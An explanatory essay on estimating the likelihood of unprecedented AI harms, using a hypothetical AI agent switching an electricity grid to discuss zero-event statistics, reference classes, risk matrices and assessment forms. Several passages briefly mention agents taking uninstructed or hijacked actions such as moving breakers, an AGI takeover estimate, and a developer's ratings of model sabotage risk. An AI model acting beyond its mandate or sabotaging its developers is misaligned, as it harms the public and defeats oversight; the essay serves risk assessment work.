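# Assigning probabilities to AI harms that have no historical base rates

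## Likelihood estimates and harms that have never happened

An impact assessment is a structured examination of how a planned system could affect people, organisations or the environment. The system's owner normally carries it out before putting the system into use. Planners and regulators have used impact assessments for decades on roads, chemicals and personal data, and they now apply them to artificial intelligence. The assessor lists the harms the system might cause, rates each one, and decides which need safeguards. In most formats, the assessor rates how severe each harm would be and how probable it is, and must state the probability in a likelihood field, in words, as a band or as a number.

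The likelihood field on a risk assessment form is easy to fill in for familiar harms. For example, a hospital that has run the same scheduling software for six years can count the missed appointments. Assessors have no such count for catastrophic harms from AI, but they still have to fill in the field.

Organisations pair probability with severity because they have to rank unlike things. They need a common scale to decide whether to spend money on a fault that annoys customers every week or an accident that might kill people once a century. The simplest way to do this is to multiply probability by severity. A 1% chance per year of an accident that would kill 100 people comes to one expected death a year, the same as a fault that reliably kills one person annually. Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood band and a severity band into one risk rating, and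 some forms, including the Australian government's, have the matrix built in. The rating then determines how much work follows. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the EU's approach as setting stricter rules for AI applications with higher risk. When a form ties safeguards to the rating, an assessor who gets the likelihood wrong by a factor of a hundred may also change which safeguards anyone asks for.

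### Three official wordings

Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk in terms of both how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. The definition includes no formula for combining the two and no instructions for cases where nobody knows the probability.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly pairs likelihood with magnitude in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that the agency is now revising. NIST drew its definition of risk from a general international standard on risk management and a US federal circular, so the pairing predates its use for AI. Under MAP 5.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations identify and document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact (both potentially beneficial and harmful)". They base this on expected use,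 past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders, or other data. Most of these sources record past events, so nearly all useful evidence about a harm without precedent has to come under "other data".

Another NIST item, MEASURE 1.1, does allow for gaps by having organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. On that reading, readers can learn something about the assessor's knowledge from a blank likelihood field, but nothing about the system.

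The makers of the most advanced models have the most explicit duty to estimate. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for these companies to comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, and its chairs drafted it on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Measure 3.4, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, reads: "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, as long as the methods behind them are at least state of the art. A company may give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", place the risk in a matrix cell such as "probability: unlikely" by "impact: high", or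 set a percentage range against a range of damage in euros.

A company that calls a harm "unlikely" instead of giving a number is still making a claim about probability, and its readers have to guess whether the word means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

The drafters evidently expected little evidence. Before estimating anything, signatories develop scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2), gather material such as incident data, forecasts and expert interviews (Measure 3.1), and use it to model the risk (Measure 3.3). When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they add a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments (Measure 4.1). One of the recitals also invokes the precautionary principle. Signatories normally judge acceptability against tiers based on what the model can do, and they may add risk estimates to those tiers.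 So a signatory must estimate a probability and consider it, but need not use it as the criterion for acceptability.

### The grid case

The Code addresses companies that make models. A firm that uses someone else's model would fill in something closer to NIST's format. A hypothetical electricity operator, with invented figures throughout, illustrates the difficulty. The operator wants an AI agent, software that pursues a goal through its own sequence of actions, to carry out switching on its network, which means opening and closing the breakers that route power. The harm under assessment is a deadly regional blackout caused by the agent.

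The NIST concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists tools that infrastructure operators may use, including AI agents that respond to cyberattacks and AI systems that predict and maintain system stability.

Suppose that comparable agents have run comparable networks for a combined 20 system-years (one system-year is one network under an agent's control for one year) without a deadly blackout. The operator's engineers know how many homes and hospitals would lose power, so they can fill in the severity field with little trouble, but it is less clear what they should write in the likelihood field.

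### What kind of number the field can hold

Suppose the operator's risk manager enters "0.5% a year". That would be a frequency if agents had run for 1,000 system-years and five of those years had included a deadly blackout. It could also be the output of a model, if engineers simulated wrong switching commands on a digital copy of the network, measured how often the fault spread, and multiplied that by an assumed rate of wrong commands. Or it could be a degree of belief, meaning the odds at which a well-informed engineer would bet given everything she knows, whether or not she has any counts to base them on.

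A likelihood field usually has no room for the source of a figure, so a frequency, a model's output and a degree of belief look identical once entered, though they go wrong in different ways. A frequency misleads when the future differs from the past it was drawn from. A model's output misleads when the model's structure or inputs are wrong, and because those inputs are themselves frequencies or beliefs, it can have the faults of both. A degree of belief misleads when the person who holds it is badly calibrated, so that events she rates at 1 in 200 happen far more or less often than that.

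An event's base rate is how often it has occurred in a defined set of past cases. The reference class is the set of cases that someone has judged similar enough to supply that rate. Forecasters like to start from base rates because a count constrains intuition. This requires a count and agreement about which cases belong in the class.

Uncertainty about a harm can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so more study will not remove it. Whether lightning hits a given substation next July is mostly uncertain in this way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the agent's software either has a flaw that makes it misread a rare combination of alarms or it doesn't, and the operator doesn't know which. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability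 of Software-Based Systems* that much of the uncertainty about whether software is safe is epistemic, and that expert judgment will therefore continue to play an important role in safety cases.

A 2% estimate can describe either a random failure that could happen in any year or uncertainty about whether a flaw exists. Suppose one agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a regional blackout at random, and another has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that is certain to cause one in its first hot summer. Both operators would correctly enter 2% for the first year. Over twenty years, the chance of a blackout rises to about one in three for the first agent but stays at 2% for the second. The second operator could reduce that risk by checking for the flaw and fixing it.

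### Why there may be no base rate

The simplest reason a harm has no base rate is that it has never happened. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) defines it as estimating the probability of something conceivable that has not yet happened in the available data. The examples it cites include a surgical record that is still perfect and an airline that has never had a fatality.

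Even when a harm has never happened, there are sometimes smaller events to count. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises definitions for agents that depart from their mandate, published in October 2026 by NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A "control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" stops short of that but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. One of the agencies' examples is the unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, which on a power network would include moving a breaker.

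Counts of such events might one day help estimate the likelihood of the grid case. For now, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST still plans to examine what organisations need in order to report and share information about AI incidents, so nobody has a dependable total or the number of operating hours to divide it by. Even with a rate of stray breaker movements, somebody would still have to judge what share of them could grow into a blackout.

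Finally, a long record may exist but be out of date. If the agent's supplier replaces the underlying model twice a year, the record of earlier versions covers software that is no longer in use. The hypothetical operator has all of these problems at once: no blackouts, perhaps a few unexplained switching errors, and a supplier that keeps shipping updates.

### What twenty clean years show

The risk of a blackout can be above zero even when the observed frequency is zero, as it is after 20 system-years without one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed the same problem in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, after surgeons claimed zero mortality for their series of keyhole operations. They recommended a simple formula for the largest risk consistent with such a record.

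The formula assumes that the chance of a blackout is *p* in every system-year and that years are independent. The chance of *n* clean years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, twenty clean years would still come up about 12% of the time, so the operator's record could easily be luck. A higher *p* makes such a record less likely, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which its chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which is why the formula is called the rule of three. For the grid case it gives 3/20, or 15% a year. Eypasch and colleagues offer the shortcut for *n* above 30, and at 20 it is slightly too high, since the exact answer is 13.9%.

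That 15% is the upper limit of what is plausible given the record. An operator who wants a central estimate needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a distribution of belief over the possible values of *p* before seeing the record) and updates it on the data. Winkler and colleagues use beta priors, which are easy to interpret because holding a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* further trials without an event, the mean estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

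Laplace's rule of succession is equivalent to using a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally credible. It gives 1/22, or 4.5% a year. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for assuming as little as possible, and it gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

| Method | Formula for *n* event-free years | Result for *n* = 20 | Event-free system-years needed to get below 1 in 10,000 |
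|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0/*n* | 0% | 1 |
| Jeffreys prior, mean | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 2.4% | about 5,000 |
| Laplace's rule, mean | 1/(*n* + 2) | 4.5% | about 10,000 |
| Rule of three, 95% upper bound | 3/*n* | 15% | about 30,000 |

The numerators of the two Bayesian estimates, 1 and 0.5, come entirely from the priors, and the twenty years of operation affect only the denominators. Choosing Laplace over Jeffreys therefore nearly doubles the estimated risk of a blackout with no new evidence. Winkler and colleagues show that, across the symmetric priors used to represent ignorance, the 95th percentile for *n* = 20 ranges from 13.3% down to arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that no one can regard such an analysis as objective. They also point out that all of these priors put half their weight on values of *p* above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a surgical complication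 or a blackout.

Their remedy is to base the prior on what is already known. In their main example, a contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. If the analyst instead starts from the old agent's 0.15% and is 95% sure beforehand that the new risk is below 0.75%, the updated mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%. This is persuasive for contrast agents because a similar product has a long record, but it is much less clear what would serve as the comparison for an AI system that controls switching on a power grid.

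Winkler and colleagues argue against entering a high estimate, such as the operator's 15%, just to be on the safe side. Their example comes from one author's family. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The cautious-looking rule-of-three value for the false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while an estimate that used all the available information implied 5.3%. Overstating the false-positive rate made the danger look smaller, because a positive result is weaker evidence of the disorder when false positives are more common.

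*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the rule of three, warns that combining several of the rule's upper bounds compounds their pessimism, and that using the rule to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments. Suppose the operator's human staff have done the switching for 200 years' worth of operation, also without a deadly blackout. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% for the staff and 15% for the agent. The agent looks ten times as dangerous only because its record is shorter.

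### How long a record would have to be

For a harm on this scale, a regulator might tolerate a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Showing that the rate is below that would take about 30,000 system-years without an event, by the rule of three. A hundred networks running in parallel would need 300 years to accumulate that many. The existing record does little to distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout each year has a 99.8% chance of getting through twenty years without one, while an agent a hundred times worse still has an 82% chance.

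Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion event-free hours, or about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that nobody can confirm such dependability numerically, and the drafters of IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety, likewise recommend statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the argument to self-driving vehicles. Bayesian methods let an assessor combine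 the miles driven with other evidence, but at such high reliability the other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs, so most of the case would rest on it.

### Why an AI agent's clean years count for less

Every figure so far assumes that system-years are independent and that the system stays the same, but neither assumption suits an AI agent.

The exact 95% upper bound of 13.9% assumes that the 20 system-years are independent. If they come from ten networks that ran copies of one model over the same two mild years, a flaw that only a heatwave would expose could not have appeared in any of them. In the extreme case, where all ten copies would fail together or not at all, the record contains only two independent trials, and the bound rises to 78%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*,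 studied this effect on the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independent, identically distributed tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic, since software can be very likely to pass extensive testing without a failure even when its true failure probability is undesirably high. They instead include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and derive cautious bounds from it.

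A clean record can also mean that nobody noticed the failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions errors in the test oracle, which decides whether a run counts as a success, and concludes that assessors need additional evidence to rule out such pessimistic explanations before they rely on the record. When a medical trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long. The grid operator would want to know whether anyone logged when a human overrode the agent, and whether the agents ever operated during a winter peak.

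If the supplier swapped the underlying model after 17 of the 20 system-years, a strict assessor would count only the last three, which gives an upper bound of 63%. A less strict assessor can try to use the older evidence too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that does this for self-driving vehicles through conservative Bayesian inference, which combines operating data with cautious prior beliefs. Safe operation before a change can support claims about the vehicle afterward, assuming the change was an improvement. For conventional software, an engineer can sometimes defend that assumption by inspecting what changed. With a retrained model, she has much less to inspect, and an update that makes the agent better at routine switching could make it worse in an emergency.

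Even "failure" needs a definition before anyone can count failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes any reliability claim depend on a well-defined failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. In the grid case, that means deciding whether a blackout that a technician averted at the last minute counts as a failure, and which loads, seasons and network layouts the claim covers. The paper also rejects capability scores as a measure of reliability, because they do not measure the probability that a system will perform correctly, without unacceptable side effects, over repeated demands. An agent's 98% score on a switching benchmark therefore does not give the operator a likelihood to enter in the field.

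### Which past cases to count

All of this assumed that the right past cases were those of comparable AI agents, but the operator could have chosen others. Suppose its industry has records for 2,000 network-years, with ten deadly regional blackouts, and investigators traced one of the ten to automated controls (these figures are also invented).

The more closely past cases resemble the agent, the fewer of them there are. If the reference class is all deadly blackouts, the base rate is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5% a year. Most of those blackouts began with storms or broken equipment, so the figure describes the existing danger to customers, and the operator has to assess how much the agent adds to it. If the class is failures of automation, the rate drops to 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. That class is closer to the harm on the form, but the automation in it followed fixed rules and did not devise its own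 plans. If the class is AI agents, the operator again has zero events in 20 system-years, and the estimate can be anything between 0% and 15% depending on the method.

The estimate can also depend on how incidents are defined. Under the US agencies' wording, when an attacker plants instructions in an agent's input, the resulting action counts as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. An operator who took its base rate from a register of control incidents could therefore miss every hijacked agent, even though a blackout started by a hijacked agent would be just as deadly.

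Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a self-described rough exercise, uses past cases to estimate the chance of human extinction from superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across the board. The starting probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the choice of reference classes and the method of combining them. Treating the arrival of such AI like the arrival of a newly dominant species gives a weighted average of 6.69%. The average is more than a thousand times lower, at 0.00539%, when the reference class is other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics.

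A third class in the same exercise, threatening inventions of the past, also has the zero-numerator problem, because no invention has yet wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff therefore applies the Jeffreys prior and obtains values from 0.61% to 6.33%. Inverting the formula gives about 80 harmless trials for the lower value and about 7 for the higher. The number of trials depends on whether one counts individual inventions or broad categories of them, and the historical record gives no basis for choosing between the two.

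Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that supports its view, so the classes don't advance the argument. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not damning, because some classes are more plausible than others and because the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The second reason seems stronger, and it applies directly to the grid case. An operator who enters 0.05% is assuming that an AI agent will black out a region no more often than fixed-rule control software has, and a reviewer who knows this can ask for the evidence.

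## How an unknown likelihood comes to be recorded as negligible

The grid operator's twenty system-years without an incident were compatible with an annual probability anywhere from 0% to 15%, so the most accurate entry for likelihood would be "we don't know". But a form with fixed bands doesn't allow that answer, so the risk manager has to pick a band. A few choices that each look reasonable can then turn an unknown probability into a low risk rating that nobody looks at again.

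The Australian Government's AI impact assessment tool makes these choices easy to follow because the Digital Transformation Agency, which maintains it, has published drafts, guidance and pilot results. Federal agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the AI uses covered by the government's AI policy. According to the Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool* page, the duty falls on "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are mostly departments and similar public bodies. A private electricity company would not have to use the tool, so this example assumes that the hypothetical operator uses it voluntarily.

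The form has twelve sections, and the first four are a threshold assessment. In section 3, an official called the assessing officer rates the likelihood and consequence (the form's word for severity) of eight kinds of risk, then looks up each pair in a risk matrix to get a risk rating. The highest of the eight risk ratings becomes the overall rating. If all eight are low, the officer can ask for approval to stop at section 4. If any is medium or high, the officer must also complete sections 5 to 12.

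### From "unknown" to "rare"

The figures here come from a pilot version that agencies tested in late 2024. The likelihood bands are from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, and the matrix is from the pilot form's *3. Threshold assessment*. An older matrix in the agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* has identical ratings. The current guidance, *3. Inherent risk assessment*, keeps the procedure but refers officers to the tool for the bands and the matrix.

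| Likelihood | Probability | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 91% and above | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | 61–90% | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | 31–60% | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Less than 5% | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

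The bands run from 0 to 100%, and none of them means "unknown". An officer with no estimate will probably go by the verbal descriptions, and "rare" covers risks that arise only in "exceptional circumstances" or from "a combination of unusual events". That fits almost any harm that has never happened. Someone imagining how an AI agent could black out a region, for example, might picture a heatwave, a misread alarm and a distracted supervisor on the same afternoon. The officer then records a probability below 5% because that story matches the description of "rare".

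The operator's record doesn't support that entry. The record gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9%, which falls in the "unlikely" band, and the operator would need about 59 years without an incident to bring the bound below 5%.

The entry also doesn't show how uncertain the officer was. The top four bands together run from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20. "Rare" covers everything below 5%, and the range from 5% down to one in a billion alone spans a factor of about 50 million. Most of the disagreement among informed people about catastrophic harms falls within this band.

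The rating also depends on the period considered, and the descriptions mostly refer to the "foreseeable future" without a stated length. A harm with an estimated probability of 4.5% a year is "rare" if the officer considers only the first year of operation, but "possible" over ten years, because the probability rises to roughly one in three.

The matrix then converts the likelihood into a rating. If the officer enters "rare" when "unlikely" was right, a severe risk drops from high to medium and a moderate risk drops from medium to low. The drop to medium exempts the project from the AI policy's additional requirements for high-risk uses, and the drop to low can end the assessment.

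However, a catastrophe that the officer correctly enters as severe cannot be rated low, because the matrix rates a risk that is "rare" and "severe" as medium. The Australian matrix is better in this respect than its critics might expect. For the blackout to be treated as low risk, somebody must also understate its consequences or leave it off the form.

### Where a catastrophe belongs on the form

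The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* covers eight kinds of risk: access to services, discrimination, stereotyping, privacy, two kinds of security concern, reputation, and a general category for harm to people, businesses or the environment. A deadly blackout belongs in the last category, where the table describes "widespread, profound harm" at the severe level and "noticeable negative effects on the public" at the moderate level.

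Each category gets one rating, although the same agent could cause many different accidents. Suppose the risk manager thinks of a switching error that cuts power to a suburb for forty minutes, the kind of event her company has dealt with before. She might reasonably rate the consequence "moderate". If she then considers how likely the agent is to cause something worse and enters "rare", she has combined the consequence of one event with the likelihood of another, and the matrix gives a risk rating of "low".

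The table may not prompt her to think of deaths, since none of its eight categories mentions them at any level. The pilot's table had a ninth category, omitted from the current one, for AI that influences decisions, and its severe level included "potentially endangering lives". The current table's examples are only illustrative, so an officer can still count deaths as severe, but an accident that kills ten people would get the same consequence level as one that kills ten thousand.

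An assessment can also omit catastrophic harms entirely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left terrorist attacks out of an environmental review, partly because it could not quantify the risk, and a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2006. The Australian tool's introduction offers some protection against such omissions by telling agencies with highly complex or novel uses to look for impacts that the tool does not cover.

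Unknown likelihoods are less of a problem when agencies decide whether a use needs an assessment. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a use is in scope if its failure or misuse "could lead to more than insignificant harm", whatever the probability. The guidance also asks agencies to consider uses in critical infrastructure carefully, but does not automatically class them as high-risk. An AI agent that operates switches in a power network would therefore reach section 3.

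An officer who gets a medium rating has three options: complete the full assessment, abandon the project, or amend the scope or function until the rating is low. Amending can be the best option. For example, an operator that lets the agent recommend switching steps but not carry them out removes much of the hazard. But if the likelihood was a guess, a small amendment may be enough to justify a lower guess. The pilot's guidance, also titled *3. Threshold assessment*, let officers amend the planned risk controls as well, so a promised safeguard could lower the rating. The current version prevents this by having officers rate the risk before any new controls.

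### Multiplying the scores

Some organisations use a simpler method, scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. A catastrophe with the lowest likelihood scores 5 (1 × 5), as does a trivial fault that is almost certain (5 × 1). If scores up to 5 count as low, neither the deadly blackout nor a misspelt label on the control-room screen requires further work.

The tie is sometimes correct. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. Harms with likelihood 1 and severity 5, likelihood 5 and severity 1, and 3 on both scales then have the same expected loss, but multiplying the ranks gives scores of 5, 5 and 9. Multiplication therefore places middling hazards above extreme ones that are equally large. Adding the ranks would correctly give all three harms a 6, but only because both scales have equal tenfold steps, which few forms use.

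Australian-style percentage bands make this worse for catastrophes. If a form's lowest band is "less than 5%", a one-in-thirty event and a one-in-thirty-million event both get a likelihood score of 1, and no severity score can recover the difference.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined mathematically how well risk matrices preserve the order of risks measured as probability multiplied by loss. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

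The pilot's matrix does both once the consequence levels have monetary values. Suppose a moderate loss is A$1 million to A$10 million and a severe loss is above A$100 million. These thresholds are invented because the form has none.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | A$5 billion | A$200 million | Medium |
| B | 6% | A$110 million | A$6.6 million | High |
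| C | 4% | A$10 million | A$400,000 | Low |
| D | 1 in a billion | A$110 million | A$0.11 | Medium |

Hazard B gets a higher rating than hazard A, although B's expected loss is about one-thirtieth of A's. Hazard D, with an expected loss of eleven cents, requires a full assessment, while hazard C does not.

Cox also showed that a risk matrix can be worse than useless when severe hazards tend to be unlikely and mild ones likely. In his example, probability and loss each run from 0 to 1 and count as high above 0.5. A hazard is rated medium if one of the two is high, and low if neither is. A hazard with probability 0.6 and loss 0.15 is therefore rated medium, though its expected loss is only 0.09. One with probability 0.4 and loss 0.35 is rated low, though its expected loss is 0.14. When every hazard's probability and loss add up to 0.75, as they do for these two, the medium hazards always have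 smaller expected losses than the low ones, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to deal with the medium ones first. Catastrophic AI harms fit one end of this pattern, since people generally consider them severe and unlikely.

One of Cox's proofs shows why designers can't simply change the rating for "rare and severe" to high. They presumably want every risk with the top rating to be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. But the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, so the "rare and severe" cell always includes some hazards with almost no expected loss, less than that of some hazards rated low. Rating that cell high would therefore break the ordering. The Australian matrix satisfies Cox's condition because nothing in its "rare" row is rated above medium.

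The better fix is to divide the band. If a form had separate rows for 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, only the last row would include zero, and the designers could give a severe harm in the 1 in 100 row a high rating without breaking the condition. But the extra rows don't help an assessor who can't choose between them, such as one who doesn't know whether the blackout risk is 4% or 0.004%.

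Cox advised organisations to use risk matrices with caution and to explain the judgments built into them. That seems fair, since a matrix can start a useful discussion among engineers in an afternoon, which a full quantitative model rarely does. But the person who approves the project misses that discussion if they receive only the rating.

### What a higher rating costs the person who enters it

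The Australian guidance allows the assessing officer to be either a risk specialist or a project officer from the business area that wants to use the AI system. A project officer knows what the system is for, but may also have to do the extra work that comes with choosing a higher likelihood band.

In nearly 90% of survey responses from the three-month pilot, officials reported finishing the form itself within five working days, though one assessment took more than twenty and involved over twenty officials. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, legal teams usually needed at least several weeks to give advice. None of the fourteen assessments that went beyond the threshold stage had every section completed before the pilot ended.

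An officer who enters "rare" for the blackout will almost certainly never see evidence that the entry was wrong. If the true rate is 1% a year, the agent will probably run for decades without a blackout. An officer who enters "unlikely" faces meetings and delays within weeks. This difference can influence even an honest officer, because when the evidence is consistent with either entry, a mild preference for letting the project continue is enough to decide between them.

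The approving officer is supposed to check the rating. If the explanation beside it is "no known incidents", the officer cannot tell from it whether someone has studied the harm and found it improbable or nobody has studied it.

### The Challenger estimates

The best-known case of such a gap is the space shuttle. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report about the shuttle's reliability. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

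In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the probability that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers' answers were about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote "cannot quantify" and listed the ways NASA judged reliability, such as past experience and engineering judgment. When Feynman pressed him for a figure, he first claimed complete confidence and then, without any new evidence, settled on 1 in 100,000, the lowest estimate of the four.

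The shuttle's record at the time gave little support to either side. All 24 earlier missions had returned safely, but a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight would do so about 79% of the time. Feynman objected in particular to managers who treated earlier flights with damaged booster seals as proof that the damage was tolerable. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

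Feynman suggested that managers may have given the low figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. The second possibility matters for impact assessments because rules against bad faith would not catch a sincere mistake. The case is limited as evidence because Feynman collected his estimates informally, after the accident. He could also ask engineers with relevant knowledge, and their answers roughly agreed. Engineers assessing an AI agent on a power network might disagree with one another as much as those managers disagreed with their engineers.

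### What the Australian pilot found

No published audit or pilot report appears to show AI assessors choosing the lowest likelihood band because they had no data. The Australian pilot produced closely related data, published in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Twenty-one agencies reported 43 assessments, of which 22 ended at the threshold stage as low-risk and only two had a high rating.

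Many of the low ratings may be accurate. Most participants tested simple uses at an early stage, without sensitive data, and said their agencies were reluctant to attempt anything riskier. But the Digital Transformation Agency says there may also be few high-risk cases because officials unfamiliar with AI-specific risks rated some uses too low. It reports that less experienced officers tended to "underrate or overlook risks they weren't aware of", and participants said that assessors "don't know what they don't know". Officials found the risk assessment the hardest part, with 43% of survey responses naming it as challenging.

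This is evidence that officers underrate harms through ignorance, either because they treat an unknown likelihood as rare or because they never thought of the harm. The pilot doesn't show which happened, because the agency studied how people completed the form, not what they wrote in it. Someone could find out fairly easily by sampling finished forms and checking how many "rare" entries cite any evidence beyond the absence of incidents.

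The agency responded by considering a list of features that would automatically raise a use's rating above low. Its guidance also tells officers to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain, but this can only help those who notice their uncertainty. The Queensland Government's *FAIRA framework* instead asks assessors to report knowledge gaps to decision makers, who can then choose suitable controls. New South Wales has replaced what its Office for AI called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that sets the level of oversight automatically, as iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Automation takes the choice away from the project officer, but whoever writes the rules still has to decide how to rate an unknown likelihood.

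### What "negligible" and "very low" commit their authors to

The French data protection authority, CNIL, rates the likelihood of privacy risks in words alone, as negligible, limited, significant or maximum. "Negligible" means that it does not seem possible for the source of the risk to carry out the threat, and CNIL's example is the theft of paper documents from a room with a badge reader and an access code. An assessor who knows about locks and burglary can apply that test quite well. With a new kind of AI agent, whether an accident seems possible depends heavily on how much the assessor knows, so the definition may give the least informed assessor the most reason to record the likelihood as negligible.

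Calling a risk "negligible" rather than "unlikely" also implies that one may neglect it, which depends on the size of the loss as well as the probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a late report is negligible, but the same chance of a deadly blackout may be exactly the limit a regulator sets.

Developers of advanced AI models use similar words for much larger harms. Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company saw a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's misaligned actions (actions towards ends its developers did not intend) would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. It rated the misalignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

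The change means that Anthropic considers the risk higher than it was two months earlier, but it gives little indication of how much higher. The wording would fit a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 1% to 2%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, "very low" could mean one expected death, at a probability of 1 in a million, or 1,000, at 1 in 1,000. Unless a company attaches a probability range to each word, readers cannot compare its rating with a rival's or with any limit a regulator might set, and no later event could show that the rating was wrong.

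Even specialists who draft a phrase together may disagree about its meaning. Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's intelligence estimates, recalled that he and his colleagues described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility" in a 1951 report. Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

There is a reasonable case for verbal ratings. A company that has no basis for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would mislead readers by printing either figure, and with a verbal rating at the end of a long argument, readers at least have to consult the argument. Anthropic also revised its rating upward for Opus 5.5, so it evidently does not put every unknown in the lowest band. Still, a ceiling such as "we would be surprised if this exceeded 1 in 1,000 a year" would convey the same ignorance and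 give readers a figure to hold the company to.

### The opposite error

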